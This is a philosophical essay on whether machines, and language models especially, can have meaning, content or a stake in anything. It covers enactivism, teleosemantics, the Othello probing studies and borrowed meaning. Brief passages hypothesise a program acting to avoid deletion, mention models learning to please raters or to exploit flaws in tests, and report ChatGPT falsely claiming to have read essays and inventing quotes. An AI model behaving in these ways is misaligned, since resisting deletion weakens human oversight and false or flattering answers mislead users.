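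In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus (1992), the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, considers a machine that bets on horses. It can compare the horses' ages and past results, but the outcome may depend on whether the favourite is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Almost any fact might matter, and the machine can't check them all. Programmers could add rules about which facts are relevant, but the machine would then need rules about when to apply those rules. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their needs and purposes already make some facts stand out. His chapter *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior* raises the possibility that detached reasoning grows out of the involved, bodily kinds of intelligence we share with animals.

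Dreyfus called it "not in principle impossible" for machines to talk with us in ordinary language, but he doubted that the techniques of the time would achieve it. Language models achieved it with other techniques. They usually pick out what is relevant to a question, although nobody gave them rules of relevance and, as far as anyone can tell, they don't need anything. A follower of Dreyfus can reply that they learned relevance from text whose writers had needs. But that is a claim about where the ability came from, and it leaves the follower with the narrower thesis that the jockey's quarrel is relevant to the person placing the bet and not to the machine advising her, because only she can lose money.

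### A bacterium and its sugar

The *enactive* approach in cognitive science is an attempt to explain what makes something relevant to a system itself. Enactivists hold that a creature knows its world by interacting with it, without first building an internal picture of it. Their favourite example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles into a random new direction and swims off again. It compares the current sugar level with the level a few seconds earlier and delays its next tumble while the level is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar.

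A small robot could do that much, but according to enactivists, it lacks the bacterium's ability to make itself. The bacterium's membrane holds together the chemicals whose reactions produce the membrane, among other things. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the early 1970s.

The bacterium's existence is also precarious. Hans Jonas pointed out in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism continually rebuilds itself out of what it takes in, whereas fuel passes through an engine and leaves it the same engine. A bacterium that goes without food for long enough therefore falls apart, rather than just stopping as an engine does without fuel.

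Because the bacterium can fall apart, some events help it survive and others threaten it. Enactivists conclude that it has norms, or standards of success and failure, that nobody outside it has set. By these standards, sugar is good for it and strong acid is bad. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), observes that sugar is food only because there are organisms that can live on it. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for the way an organism's needs make otherwise neutral chemicals worth approaching or avoiding.

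Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in this reasoning. A cell either produces itself or is dead, so self-production alone doesn't explain how a living cell could be doing badly, or why it would be better off somewhere else. Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect that one's condition is heading towards the limits of survival and to reverse the trend before reaching them. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it isn't adaptive because it does nothing different when the wax runs low.

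The owners of Dennett and Haugeland's vending machine decided which coins it was a mistake to accept. Nobody decides this for a bacterium, yet it seems able to make mistakes. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't feed on. An enactivist can call this an error because it does the cell no good. But the bacterium can't notice the error, and a rival explanation is that it's an error because of what the cell's receptors did for its ancestors.

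Sugar may matter to the bacterium even if the bacterium doesn't represent that there is sugar nearby. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that simple organisms respond to things in purposeful ways but deny that these responses have content that could be true or false. So although the bacterium is a good example of significance, it is doubtful as an example of meaning.

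It is also unclear why continuing to exist should be the standard. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and dies there, and a mathematician may spend ten years on a theorem that does nothing to keep her alive. Enactivists reply that habits and ways of life also sustain themselves and can break down, so they have norms of their own. This is plausible, but if a self-sustaining habit is enough for norms, it isn't obvious that the habit must belong to something with a metabolism.

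The biggest gap in these arguments is the step from needs being one source of norms to their being the only source. Suppose doctors make a woman invulnerable, so she never again needs food, rest or shelter. When she thinks that the kettle is boiling, her thought still seems to be about the kettle, and it is still false if the kettle is cold. She may also go on caring about her friends. An enactivist can say that she acquired her concepts while she was vulnerable, but this again concerns where her concepts came from, and gives no reason to think her thoughts would lose their content when she lost her needs.

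The stronger claim is appealing partly because "meaning for the system" can refer to either autonomous meaning or significance. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) says that a state with autonomous meaning has meaning for the subject who is in it. He contrasts a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C, which is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. The reading's meaning depends on how users interpret it, and nothing matters to the thermometer. Since the thermometer lacks both autonomous meaning and significance, it can't show that one requires the other.

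### What would give a machine something to lose

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) split the question about machines into whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether its standards of success come from the system itself. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and they rate it more favourably than most other methods. The table gives their verdicts, with the organism they use as a model in the last row.

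| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where does the standard come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learns from labelled examples or from predicting text | No | People's labels and writing |
| Planning program | Only by checking whether it has met a fixed goal | A goal that people specify |
| Control system, such as a thermostat | Yes, from moment to moment | A target that people set |
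| Reinforcement learning system | Yes, including delayed effects of what it did | A reward rule that people write |
| System that earns reward for its own learning progress | Yes | Partly from the system's own activity |
| Organism | Yes | Its need to keep itself going |

Rafiee and Sutton grant that a reinforcement learning system gathers its own experience and can learn that an action was bad from its much later consequences. They deny that language models can evaluate their own outputs without an outside signal, because these models learn by imitating what people have written. This description fits current models less well than it fits models trained only to predict text. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and a model often finds and corrects its own errors while writing out a chain of thought. Many language models therefore belong in the same category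 as other reinforcement learning systems. Developers still choose what scores well, so the models' standards come from outside.

The main objection to the idea that a reward signal gives a machine something to lose is that the reward has no connection with whether the system goes on existing. A low score makes some behaviour less likely, but it doesn't damage the system or bring it closer to breaking down. Many systems also receive no reward once their training has ended. A weaker objection is that people chose the standard for the reward. A child doesn't choose her first standards either, and they are still her own even though she gets them from her genes and her parents.

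An energy budget supplies that connection, but only a weak one. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, known as tortoises, that headed for a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. A tortoise that failed to get there stopped, but it carried on as before once somebody charged it, so by Jonas's test it was an engine. A robot that had to repair its own parts faster than they wore out would be much more like an organism. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested a step in this direction, which was to build robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the robots would have their own condition to look after. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

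For software, the closest thing to death may be replacement. If engineers delete a program whenever it scores badly, but nothing in the program detects the danger, it has no more adaptivity than the candle flame. A program that detected the danger and acted to avoid deletion would have something like Di Paolo's adaptivity, even if it had learned that aim in training. It would still be unclear what the program would lose by being deleted, because many other computers may be running the same weights and an engineer can restore the deleted copy exactly from a file, which nobody can do for a dead bacterium.

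Engineers could remove this difference by letting a program change as it learns and keeping no backup. An enactivist might still object that the program maintains only its data, while a power station and maintenance staff keep it running. But dependence on others can't be enough to disqualify it, since a tapeworm relies on its host for nearly everything. The better objection is that a tapeworm builds its own body out of what it takes and a chatbot doesn't, though nothing about computers rules out a machine that does.

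### A conversation in which only one side has a stake

When two people talk, each brings their own norms, and the conversation changes what both of them think and do. A good class discussion can produce an idea that belongs to no single speaker. Enactivists call this *participatory sense-making*, and it requires at least two autonomous agents. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, argue that a chat with a language model only looks like participatory sense-making. They rely on an earlier account of agency, which says that an agent must mark itself off as an individual, have its own norms and take the lead in regulating its interactions with its surroundings. They say a language model doesn't meet these conditions because people have to keep it in existence and because the measure of error that shaped it in training came from outside.

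In an October 2026 paper, Cuffari and colleagues offer the term *susceptive sense-making*, from the Latin *suscipere*, to take up. They mean that the human user takes up and carries the whole meaning of the exchange, because only she has a stake, a body and a history. They suggest that this gives her more work, even though chatbots seem to save effort. A friend who has heard the same complaint eleven times may get worried and push back, but a chatbot can keep the same tone for ever, so the user has to lead the conversation and notice when it goes wrong. Cuffari and colleagues cite a study of early ChatGPT conversations by Rasenberg and colleagues, in which people who said they were about to supply files got a long answer before they could do so. The users called this "rushing".

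The rushing shows that ChatGPT was a poor listener, but people rush one another too, and a later model could learn to wait without acquiring a stake in anything. The case for a single bearer of meaning therefore rests on the conditions for being an agent, and an agent doesn't have to be human to meet them. On this account, a dog is better qualified than a chatbot to take part in making sense because it has needs, a body and a history, even though it follows very few of its owner's words and the chatbot follows all of them.

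### Whether meaning needs consciousness

Some philosophers argue that having a stake in what happens is not enough for meaning, because a machine could guard its battery without feeling anything. Masi, in *No Qualia?*, holds that meaning requires conscious experience. He argues that cameras and motors might help a language model connect words with things but would not be enough for understanding, because without experience a stream of pixels is only more data to process. In his view, nobody grasps what wetness is until they have felt water. He extends the argument to abstract words such as "justice", arguing that thoughts also have a felt quality.

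Masi draws support from Project Prakash, an Indian research project that treats blind children. Children aged 8 to 17 who gained their sight struggled at first to recognise by eye objects they knew by touch, but they improved within days. Masi takes this to show that meaning depends on connecting different kinds of experience. But the children could already consciously feel the objects, and now they could consciously see them. They lacked the connection between how a thing feels and how it looks, and they learned that with practice. This suggests that someone can have an experience without knowing what it is an experience of. Masi accepts this when he says that someone could see blue or feel a chill without any concept of the ocean or the environment.

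Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, reaches a similar conclusion from a thought experiment. Someone copies Egyptian hieroglyphs that she can't read. She is conscious and copies on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to her. In Krzanowski's view, she lacks any commitment to how things are. She puts nothing forward as true, so she can't be wrong about anything the signs describe. The example shows that consciousness doesn't give content to every sign a conscious being produces, but it doesn't show that she could be conscious without having any thoughts with content, since she presumably thinks that one of the birds she is copying faces left.

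Krzanowski's example is compatible with Masi's main claim, because consciousness might be necessary for meaning without being enough for it. Beliefs that a person isn't aware of at the time challenge the claim more directly. For example, a woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Searle answered that an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious. This preserves the link with consciousness, but someone who thinks that a state gets its content from its causes or its biological function will see no need for the condition.

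### Human needs and other needs

Of these arguments, Haugeland's story about the rat is the most closely tied to people. A visitor from a species without clothes or embarrassment might miss the joke, but the visitor could have vulnerabilities of its own, and jokes about them that we would miss. The story therefore suggests that understanding human beings requires sharing some human concerns, but it doesn't show whether understanding in general does. The enactive argument can't tie meaning to humans, because it begins with a bacterium. Masi's argument extends to any animal that has experiences, and to a conscious machine if there could be one.

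Whether the enactive argument ties meaning to living things depends on what counts as living. Autopoiesis is a kind of organisation, and its definition doesn't mention carbon or cells. When Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe introduced the idea to English readers in 1974, they illustrated it with a computer simulation. The simulation is probably not alive, because its membrane doesn't hold anything real together, but a machine that really rebuilt and regulated itself could count as living. Krzanowski likewise says that the biological or social route to meaning is not what matters, and an essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on Haugeland to argue that, with enough time, we might make computers give a damn.

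Whether anything matters to a machine also bears on its *moral status*, that is, on whether its interests count for their own sake. Content bears on this much less directly. A newborn baby has few concepts or none, but hurting the baby wrongs it because things can go badly for it. Nothing can go badly for an encyclopedia, so burning one doesn't wrong it, even if it is full of true sentences. Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, thought that disputes about whether machines really understand were merely about definitions, but that an ethical question would remain. Content does make some difference to what can go badly, since only a creature that can think about next year can have its plans for next year ruined. A need to stay in existence may not be enough for moral status, since few people think that killing bacteria wrongs them. Many philosophers hold that an interest counts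 morally only if its owner can feel something, so a robot that protected its battery might have a great deal to lose and still have no moral status.

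## How a machine's internal states could have content of their own

A robot that keeps its battery from running out probably has an internal state that varies with the remaining charge. Its engineers will say that the state is about the charge, since they built it to track the charge. It is less obvious whether the state would be about anything if nobody were around to say so. Some philosophers think it could be, and have worked out in detail what would make it so. Their account is fairly easy to apply to the robot but harder to apply to a language model, which has learned most of what it can do from text.

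### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In 1980 Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, he looks up their shapes in the book, and he sends back whatever strings the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers take the results for a native speaker's answers. Searle does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

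Many critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and characters. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand the characters. This answer assumes that a man must understand whatever goes on in his head, which his critics deny. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera. Searle said that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols he couldn't read. He may be right about understanding, but a symbol that appears whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera has some connection with hamburgers, whether or not he knows it.

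In 1990, Stevan Harnad recast the puzzle as the question of how a symbol could get its meaning from anything other than more symbols or the people who already understand them. He called this the *symbol grounding problem* and compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition she looks up leads her only to more characters she doesn't understand.

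Bender and Koller's 2020 version is about text. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus might keep up the small talk but would be no help if the islander, facing an angry bear, asked how to make a weapon out of sticks. Language models now answer requests like this sensibly, partly because they have learned from a lot of text about bears and far more besides than two people's chat.

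The prediction about behaviour has failed for language models, but sensible advice might still get all its meaning from the islander who reads it. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that Bender and Koller asked whether a model understands English, and that the same doubt arises about whether anything inside the model is about coconuts.

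### Content without an interpreter

The rings of a tree carry information about its age but don't represent it, because nothing in the tree uses them to find out how old it is, and a ring missing after a drought isn't a mistake. In the 1980s Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan set out what a state needs in addition, including the right kind of history. In outline, a state represents X if:

1. it carries information about X, so that it tends to occur when X is there;
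2. evolution, learning or training kept the state because it did so;
3. the rest of the system uses the state in dealing with X.

Suppose a young blue jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. From then on, seeing orange and black wings triggers a brain state that makes the jay avoid such butterflies. Learning gave that state control over the jay's behavior because the state had occurred along with poison. If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with the same markings, it has made a mistake, whether or not anyone interprets its behavior.

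Philosophers call this approach *teleosemantics*, from the Greek word for a purpose or end. Its two founders disagreed about the first condition. Dretske thought a state must at some stage have been a reliable sign of what it represents. Millikan thought that what a state represents depends on how it is used. On her view, a rabbit's alarm state can represent a predator even if nearly every alarm is false, because running away helped the rabbit's ancestors only when a predator was there.

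Training a neural network can meet all three conditions. Suppose a factory wants a network to sort photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe:

1. The weights start out random. By chance, one unit in the middle of the network responds slightly more to red patches than to green ones.
2. The network receives a photograph and produces a verdict, which the training program compares with the right answer.
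3. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Because red tomatoes are usually ripe, these changes strengthen both the unit's response to red and the connections through which that response affects the verdict.
5. After many photographs, the unit's activity goes with ripeness, training has kept it for that reason, and later parts of the network rely on it.

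If someone shines a red lamp on a green tomato, the unit gets it wrong, even if nobody knows that the unit exists. A person supplied the right answers, but that alone doesn't make the content depend on anyone's interpretation, just as it doesn't for the student who learns chemistry from textbooks.

A language model's training is similar, except that the training data contain the word "tomato" but not the fruit itself. On this account, the model's internal states very likely represent something, but it is harder to show that they represent anything besides words.

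### The network that learned Othello

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from sequences alone. In the board game they used, Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a network, built like a small language model, to predict the next move in millions of randomly generated games, each given as a list of squares in order of play. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. After training, about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was an illegal move.

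It might have managed this by learning patterns such as "this square often follows that one". To find out, the researchers trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict from the main network's activity whether each square holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. The probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when the researchers probed an untrained network.

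A probe can show that a network's states carry information, as tree rings do, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity until the probe indicated a different colour for one disc, then let the network continue. Its predictions now fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could reach that position, so the network can't simply have been reproducing games from its training. The network was using its states' information about the board, and training had presumably kept those states because they helped it to predict moves.

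A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes worked if they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black discs from white. The network sorted discs this way although nobody had chosen that distinction for it, and the researchers had at first assumed that it sorted them by color.

But Othello is an unusually easy case. A list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas no amount of text determines the weather. Most of the games also never took place on a real board, so one could say that the network represented only a pattern in the lists. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee an accurate internal map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map they reconstructed from its predictions contained streets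 that don't exist, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours.

### Maps inside language models

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found comparable structures in Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. From the models' internal states, they could estimate where a named place is or when a named event happened. Williams calls this a *structural correspondence*, meaning that relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Rats appear to have something like this. Certain cells in a rat's brain each respond to a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. In several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

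However, structural correspondences are easy to find. The distances between states of a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore holds that a correspondence can give a state content only if the system *exploits* it, meaning that the system's processing responds to the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match the relations between things outside.

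There is some evidence that language models respond to relations of the right kind. Jack Merullo and colleagues asked models for the capital of Poland and found that certain layers added a vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal state, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector as the model was about to output "China", it tended to output "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step corresponding to Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

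Williams cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) for the link with success. When they pushed a model's activity away from the pattern that went with a city's true latitude and longitude, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activity closer helped slightly.

This still doesn't show that the internal map is a map of the Earth. People tend to write about neighbouring cities together, so the model's states might match the world only because they match the text, and the text matches the world. Williams proposes testing cases where patterns in the text differ from the facts. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's states to fit either the real capitals or the more common pairings, and see which change improves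 its performance. Chen and colleagues tested only the fit with real geography.

### What training selects for

Running that experiment requires deciding what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

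The most serious difficulty for applying teleosemantics to language models is that the first stage of training rewards correct predictions of the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. The second condition in the recipe therefore seems to give the model's states the function of predicting words, whatever else those states match.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière took up the challenge in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first appeared in 2023 and is named after the vectors that language models use instead of symbols. They distinguish several meanings of "grounding", such as linking words with perceptions or with one another, and argue that the basic issue is whether an internal state refers to something in the world. They think this requires neither a camera nor a body. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, illustrates their point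 with Aristotle, whom people today can talk about even though they know him only through texts and testimony.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look mainly to later training for the missing function. When people mark down a model's answer because it is false, its falsehood helps explain how the weights change. Williams agrees that this can give a model the task of getting facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model could acquire a suitable function from examples in a prompt, or from learning the rules of a game whose moves appear in the training text.

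Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal later stage of training should determine whether a model's states have content, since models could write impressive text before that stage. But in teleosemantics, a state's content depends on why training kept that state, not on how much of the training was of one kind. The later stage has also become less marginal since 2024. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software, where a program runs the result and checks whether it works.

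People who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer one that supports a mistake they have already made. Training on such ratings may select for saying what raters like rather than what is true, and a model can also learn to exploit flaws in an automatic test. The function of an internal state then depends on which answers training favoured, even if the model's designers intended something else.

Another reply to the prediction objection doesn't rely on later training. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how it helps them do so. Similarly, a model whose only task is to predict text might have a part whose function is to track which cities are really capitals. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone bad at geography. It might first work out the right capital and then change the answer. Researchers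 can investigate whether a given model contains such a part.

Grindrod also argues that training on text can't supply content, because a model could learn to predict a complicated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing, presumably just as well as it predicts a real one. This shows that predicting text isn't enough for content, but a model trained on text about real places could still have content, just as maps of France are about France even though someone can draw a map of an imaginary country.

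### The frog's fly

Even when a state clearly has a function, it can be hard to say exactly what it represents. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In its ancestors' ponds, most of these were flies, which were food. The state that triggers the snap might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark thing", and natural selection would have favoured it whichever it meant.

This is a form of what Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*, which also arises when bees set off the frog's state. Nicholas Shea answers it by asking which property explains why snapping was worthwhile. Being small and dark doesn't nourish a frog, so this test rules out "small dark thing". "Fly" and "food" are harder to separate, and it might be just as hard to tell whether a model's state means "capital of Poland" or "seat of the Polish government". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation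 in ML*, argue that finding similar patterns in several models won't settle such questions. Researchers need to know which part of a network carries the content, how later parts use it, and how it contributes to success and failure.

Some indeterminacy may remain after all that work, but the state could still have content. The frog's state may be less specific than either English word, in which case it would be a mistake to insist on choosing one.

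### An accidental duplicate

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, rearranging its molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks off, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy. If content depends on a history of selection or learning, Swampman has no thoughts, even though he is physically identical to Davidson.

Some teleosemanticists accept this result and say intuitions about freak accidents are a poor guide. Shea accepts it only for Swampman's first moments. Once Swampman starts interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results, he begins to acquire a history that gives his internal states content.

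Unlike Swampman, a trained language model has a training history, and so does every copy of its weights. But if a random disk fault produced an identical file, the trained model and its accidental duplicate could give the same answers by the same calculations, and on a historical theory only the trained model's states would have content. Shea's answer helps less here than it does with Davidson's double, because developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so the duplicate might never learn from its mistakes. Anyone who finds it absurd to treat the two models differently has a reason to doubt that content requires a history. If it doesn't, machines could have content more easily, through their internal organisation and their present interactions with the world.

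### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reject the attempt to find content inside the models. They say that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. On their account, people connected words with things by perceiving the world, acting in it and holding one another to account for what they said. Models work with the resulting texts, and readers restore the meaning. Even if a model's internal state tracks Paris, Floridi and colleagues think it does so only because people who had dealings with the city wrote about it.

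They express this in a mathematical framework. For a person with a question in situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

that is, if everything in the first set is also in the second. Anything left over counts as a hallucination. One of their examples is a customer service chatbot that correctly explains how to write some computer code. This is a failure, because the company's own documents contain nothing about code. By the same standard, a true discovery that nobody could have drawn from the existing sources would also be a hallucination. The formula measures how closely a model's answers keep to human knowledge, which is useful to a company with a help desk but leaves open what the model's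 states are about.

The framework can't settle that question because Floridi and colleagues built their answer into it. They define the step from output to proposition as something a human reader does. Outside the mathematics, they argue that borrowed connections aren't a model's own. Yet they say much the same about robots with cameras, which they think only process representations of the world. An eye also turns light into signals for the brain to process. They reply that people have a richer bodily and experiential contact with things. That may be true, but the argument then depends on experience rather than on where a model got its data.

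### Words that mean what the language makes them mean

Other philosophers look at the words a chatbot produces rather than its internal states. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence, the ant has said nothing. Grindrod argues that a language model's output is different because it belongs to an existing practice of using words. He uses the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing and can add information about it, and *consumers*, who rely on what others have said when they use the name. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and for Grindrod, language models are consumers of every name they use.

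He reaches the same result from Millikan's theory of language. A word survives because speakers and hearers both gain from using it in a certain way, and a new use of the word has meaning if that history helps explain the use. The history plays no part in the ant's trail, but it helps explain a model's output because training made the model sensitive to when and why people use each word.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, start from three claims that can't all be true:

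1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them intends to communicate something.
3. Chatbots don't have such intentions.

Stone and Stojnić give up the second because of how people talk. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text his child but sends the nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse tests a patient at four. The doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse this, but it would be strange to say that the message had no meaning. Similarly, people who say "tennis bat" when they intend "tennis racket" have still said "bat".

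They add that critics who call a chatbot's output false are assuming that it means something. For example, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to choose among her essays, it falsely claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written.

This account is convincing for the words. If a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is about Madrid even if its reader has never heard of the place, because its meaning comes from the English-speaking community. The chatbot could therefore have nothing in mind. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference from human language, but notes that inheritance doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Explaining that requires looking at how training turned patterns in how people use language into numbers that guide the model's answers.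 Rhee still calls the result derivative.

The newly coined names that troubled Lederman and Mahowald are a harder case for anyone who thinks that models only borrow meaning from human language. Suppose a model draws an imaginary animal in typed characters and calls its left horn "Marn". Someone who holds this view can reply that the model introduced the name with English words such as "left horn", whose inherited meaning fixed what "Marn" refers to. This reply works if the model wrote such a description, but less well if the model just started using the name and a reader has to work out from its later remarks which horn the name refers to.

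Lederman and Mahowald recognised that one natural explanation of new reference is that the model intends to refer to something, which would mean that it has attitudes much like beliefs and intentions. In Evans's terms, the model would be the producer of this small naming practice, a role that Grindrod says it does not have. Teleosemantics allows an intermediate position, in which "Marn" could have a function for two programs without either having human-like intentions, provided that they used the name to decide which part of the drawing to alter and that training had favoured this use.

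### Going the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) keep the claim that Stone and Stojnić give up, or something close to it, and conclude that chatbots do have intentions. Their *Whole Hog Thesis* is that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They begin with everyday observations, for example that someone asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answered. They then rely on connections between mental capacities to attribute a whole mind to ChatGPT: answering a question involves understanding it, giving the answer one knows involves knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and so on.

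They warn sceptics against two mistakes. The first is a version of the redescription fallacy, dismissing a model as "just" predicting words. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but nobody concludes that it is worthless. The second is treating bizarre mistakes as proof that there is no mind, since children often say bizarre things and nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

Both warnings seem right, but neither shows that ChatGPT has a mind. The argument depends almost entirely on the first observation. A sceptic like Alfred, who denies that a calculator really "says" anything, can treat "ChatGPT answered" as the same kind of loose talk. Cappelen and Dever deny that it is loose or metaphorical. If it is literally true in the full sense, the rest of the argument follows quickly, but the sceptic won't accept that it is. Stone and Stojnić also object that the thesis doesn't explain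 what it would be for a system to intend to communicate when training rewards it for the text it produces, whether or not that text conveys a particular message.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends the more modest view that people may presume a chatbot has beliefs and desires if it behaves as though it does, provided that having them doesn't require much and there is no special reason to think otherwise. The paper is more cautious about consciousness. It also gives an example of a failure that reveals little about competence. Models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure resembles poor eyesight more than an inability to count.

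A presumption like this can make it reasonable to say that a model believes Paris is in France, but it doesn't explain why the belief is about Paris. Grzankowski and colleagues' view therefore also needs an account of content, which teleosemantics could provide.

### Dennett's survival machine

People who accept all this for human beings may still feel that a machine's content is second-hand, because people made the machine. Dennett answered them in 1987 with a story. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until then. You can't rely on anyone to look after you for so long, so you build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. It will meet conditions you can't foresee, so it has to make its own decisions. On the common view, the robot's states mean something only because they serve your purposes.

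Dennett then observed that human beings are, in Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve their genes. If the robot's meanings are derived because something else designed it for a purpose, so are ours. Dennett concluded that nobody has the original meaning that people deny to machines.

His comparison is more convincing than his conclusion. Derived meaning, as defined earlier, depends on someone's use or interpretation, and genes and natural selection don't interpret anything. If selection can give a brain state its content, then human meaning is autonomous even though its cause lies outside the person. In that case, there is no obvious reason why training couldn't also give content to a machine's internal states.

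A critic can point out that the robot's builder had purposes with content of their own, while genes have none. This difference matters most when the robot is new. But suppose the robot spends two hundred years learning from damage and comes to avoid a kind of corrosive mud that its builder never imagined. The builder's wish to survive explains why the robot avoids hazards at all, but to explain why one of its states is about that mud, we would have to look at how the mud damaged it.

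## What it would be for a machine to have concepts that people lack

The robot's builder never imagined corrosive mud, but anyone who saw the mud could name it. A state can therefore have content that no person had thought of and still be about something people can easily talk about. Cappelen and Dever think a machine's concepts could be much stranger than that. They want to show that such a machine is possible, and to work out how people could recognize one and what they could do about it. They don't claim to have found one.

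### From a missing word to a missing kind of word

The mildest case is an unfamiliar predicate. A predicate is the part of a sentence that describes something, such as "is green". In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the predicate "is grue" famous. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, say January 1, 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence thus seems to support predicting both that an emerald first dug up in 2101 will be green and that it will be blue.

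Goodman wanted to know why we predict that future emeralds will be green rather than grue. The fact that the definition of "grue" mentions a date does little to explain this, because people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Eklund uses "grue" to make the different point that a language could have a simple word for what looks to us like two properties stuck together, or for something so disjointed that we could never learn to apply the word.

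Cappelen and Dever's data-mining program may have found a concept that people lack. To explain the falling lifespans, it picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure, and nobody can say what they have in common. People at least know what kind of thing they are looking for, since the program sorts cases by whether they have the factor. They could study more examples, or settle for a human concept that sorts most cases the same way.

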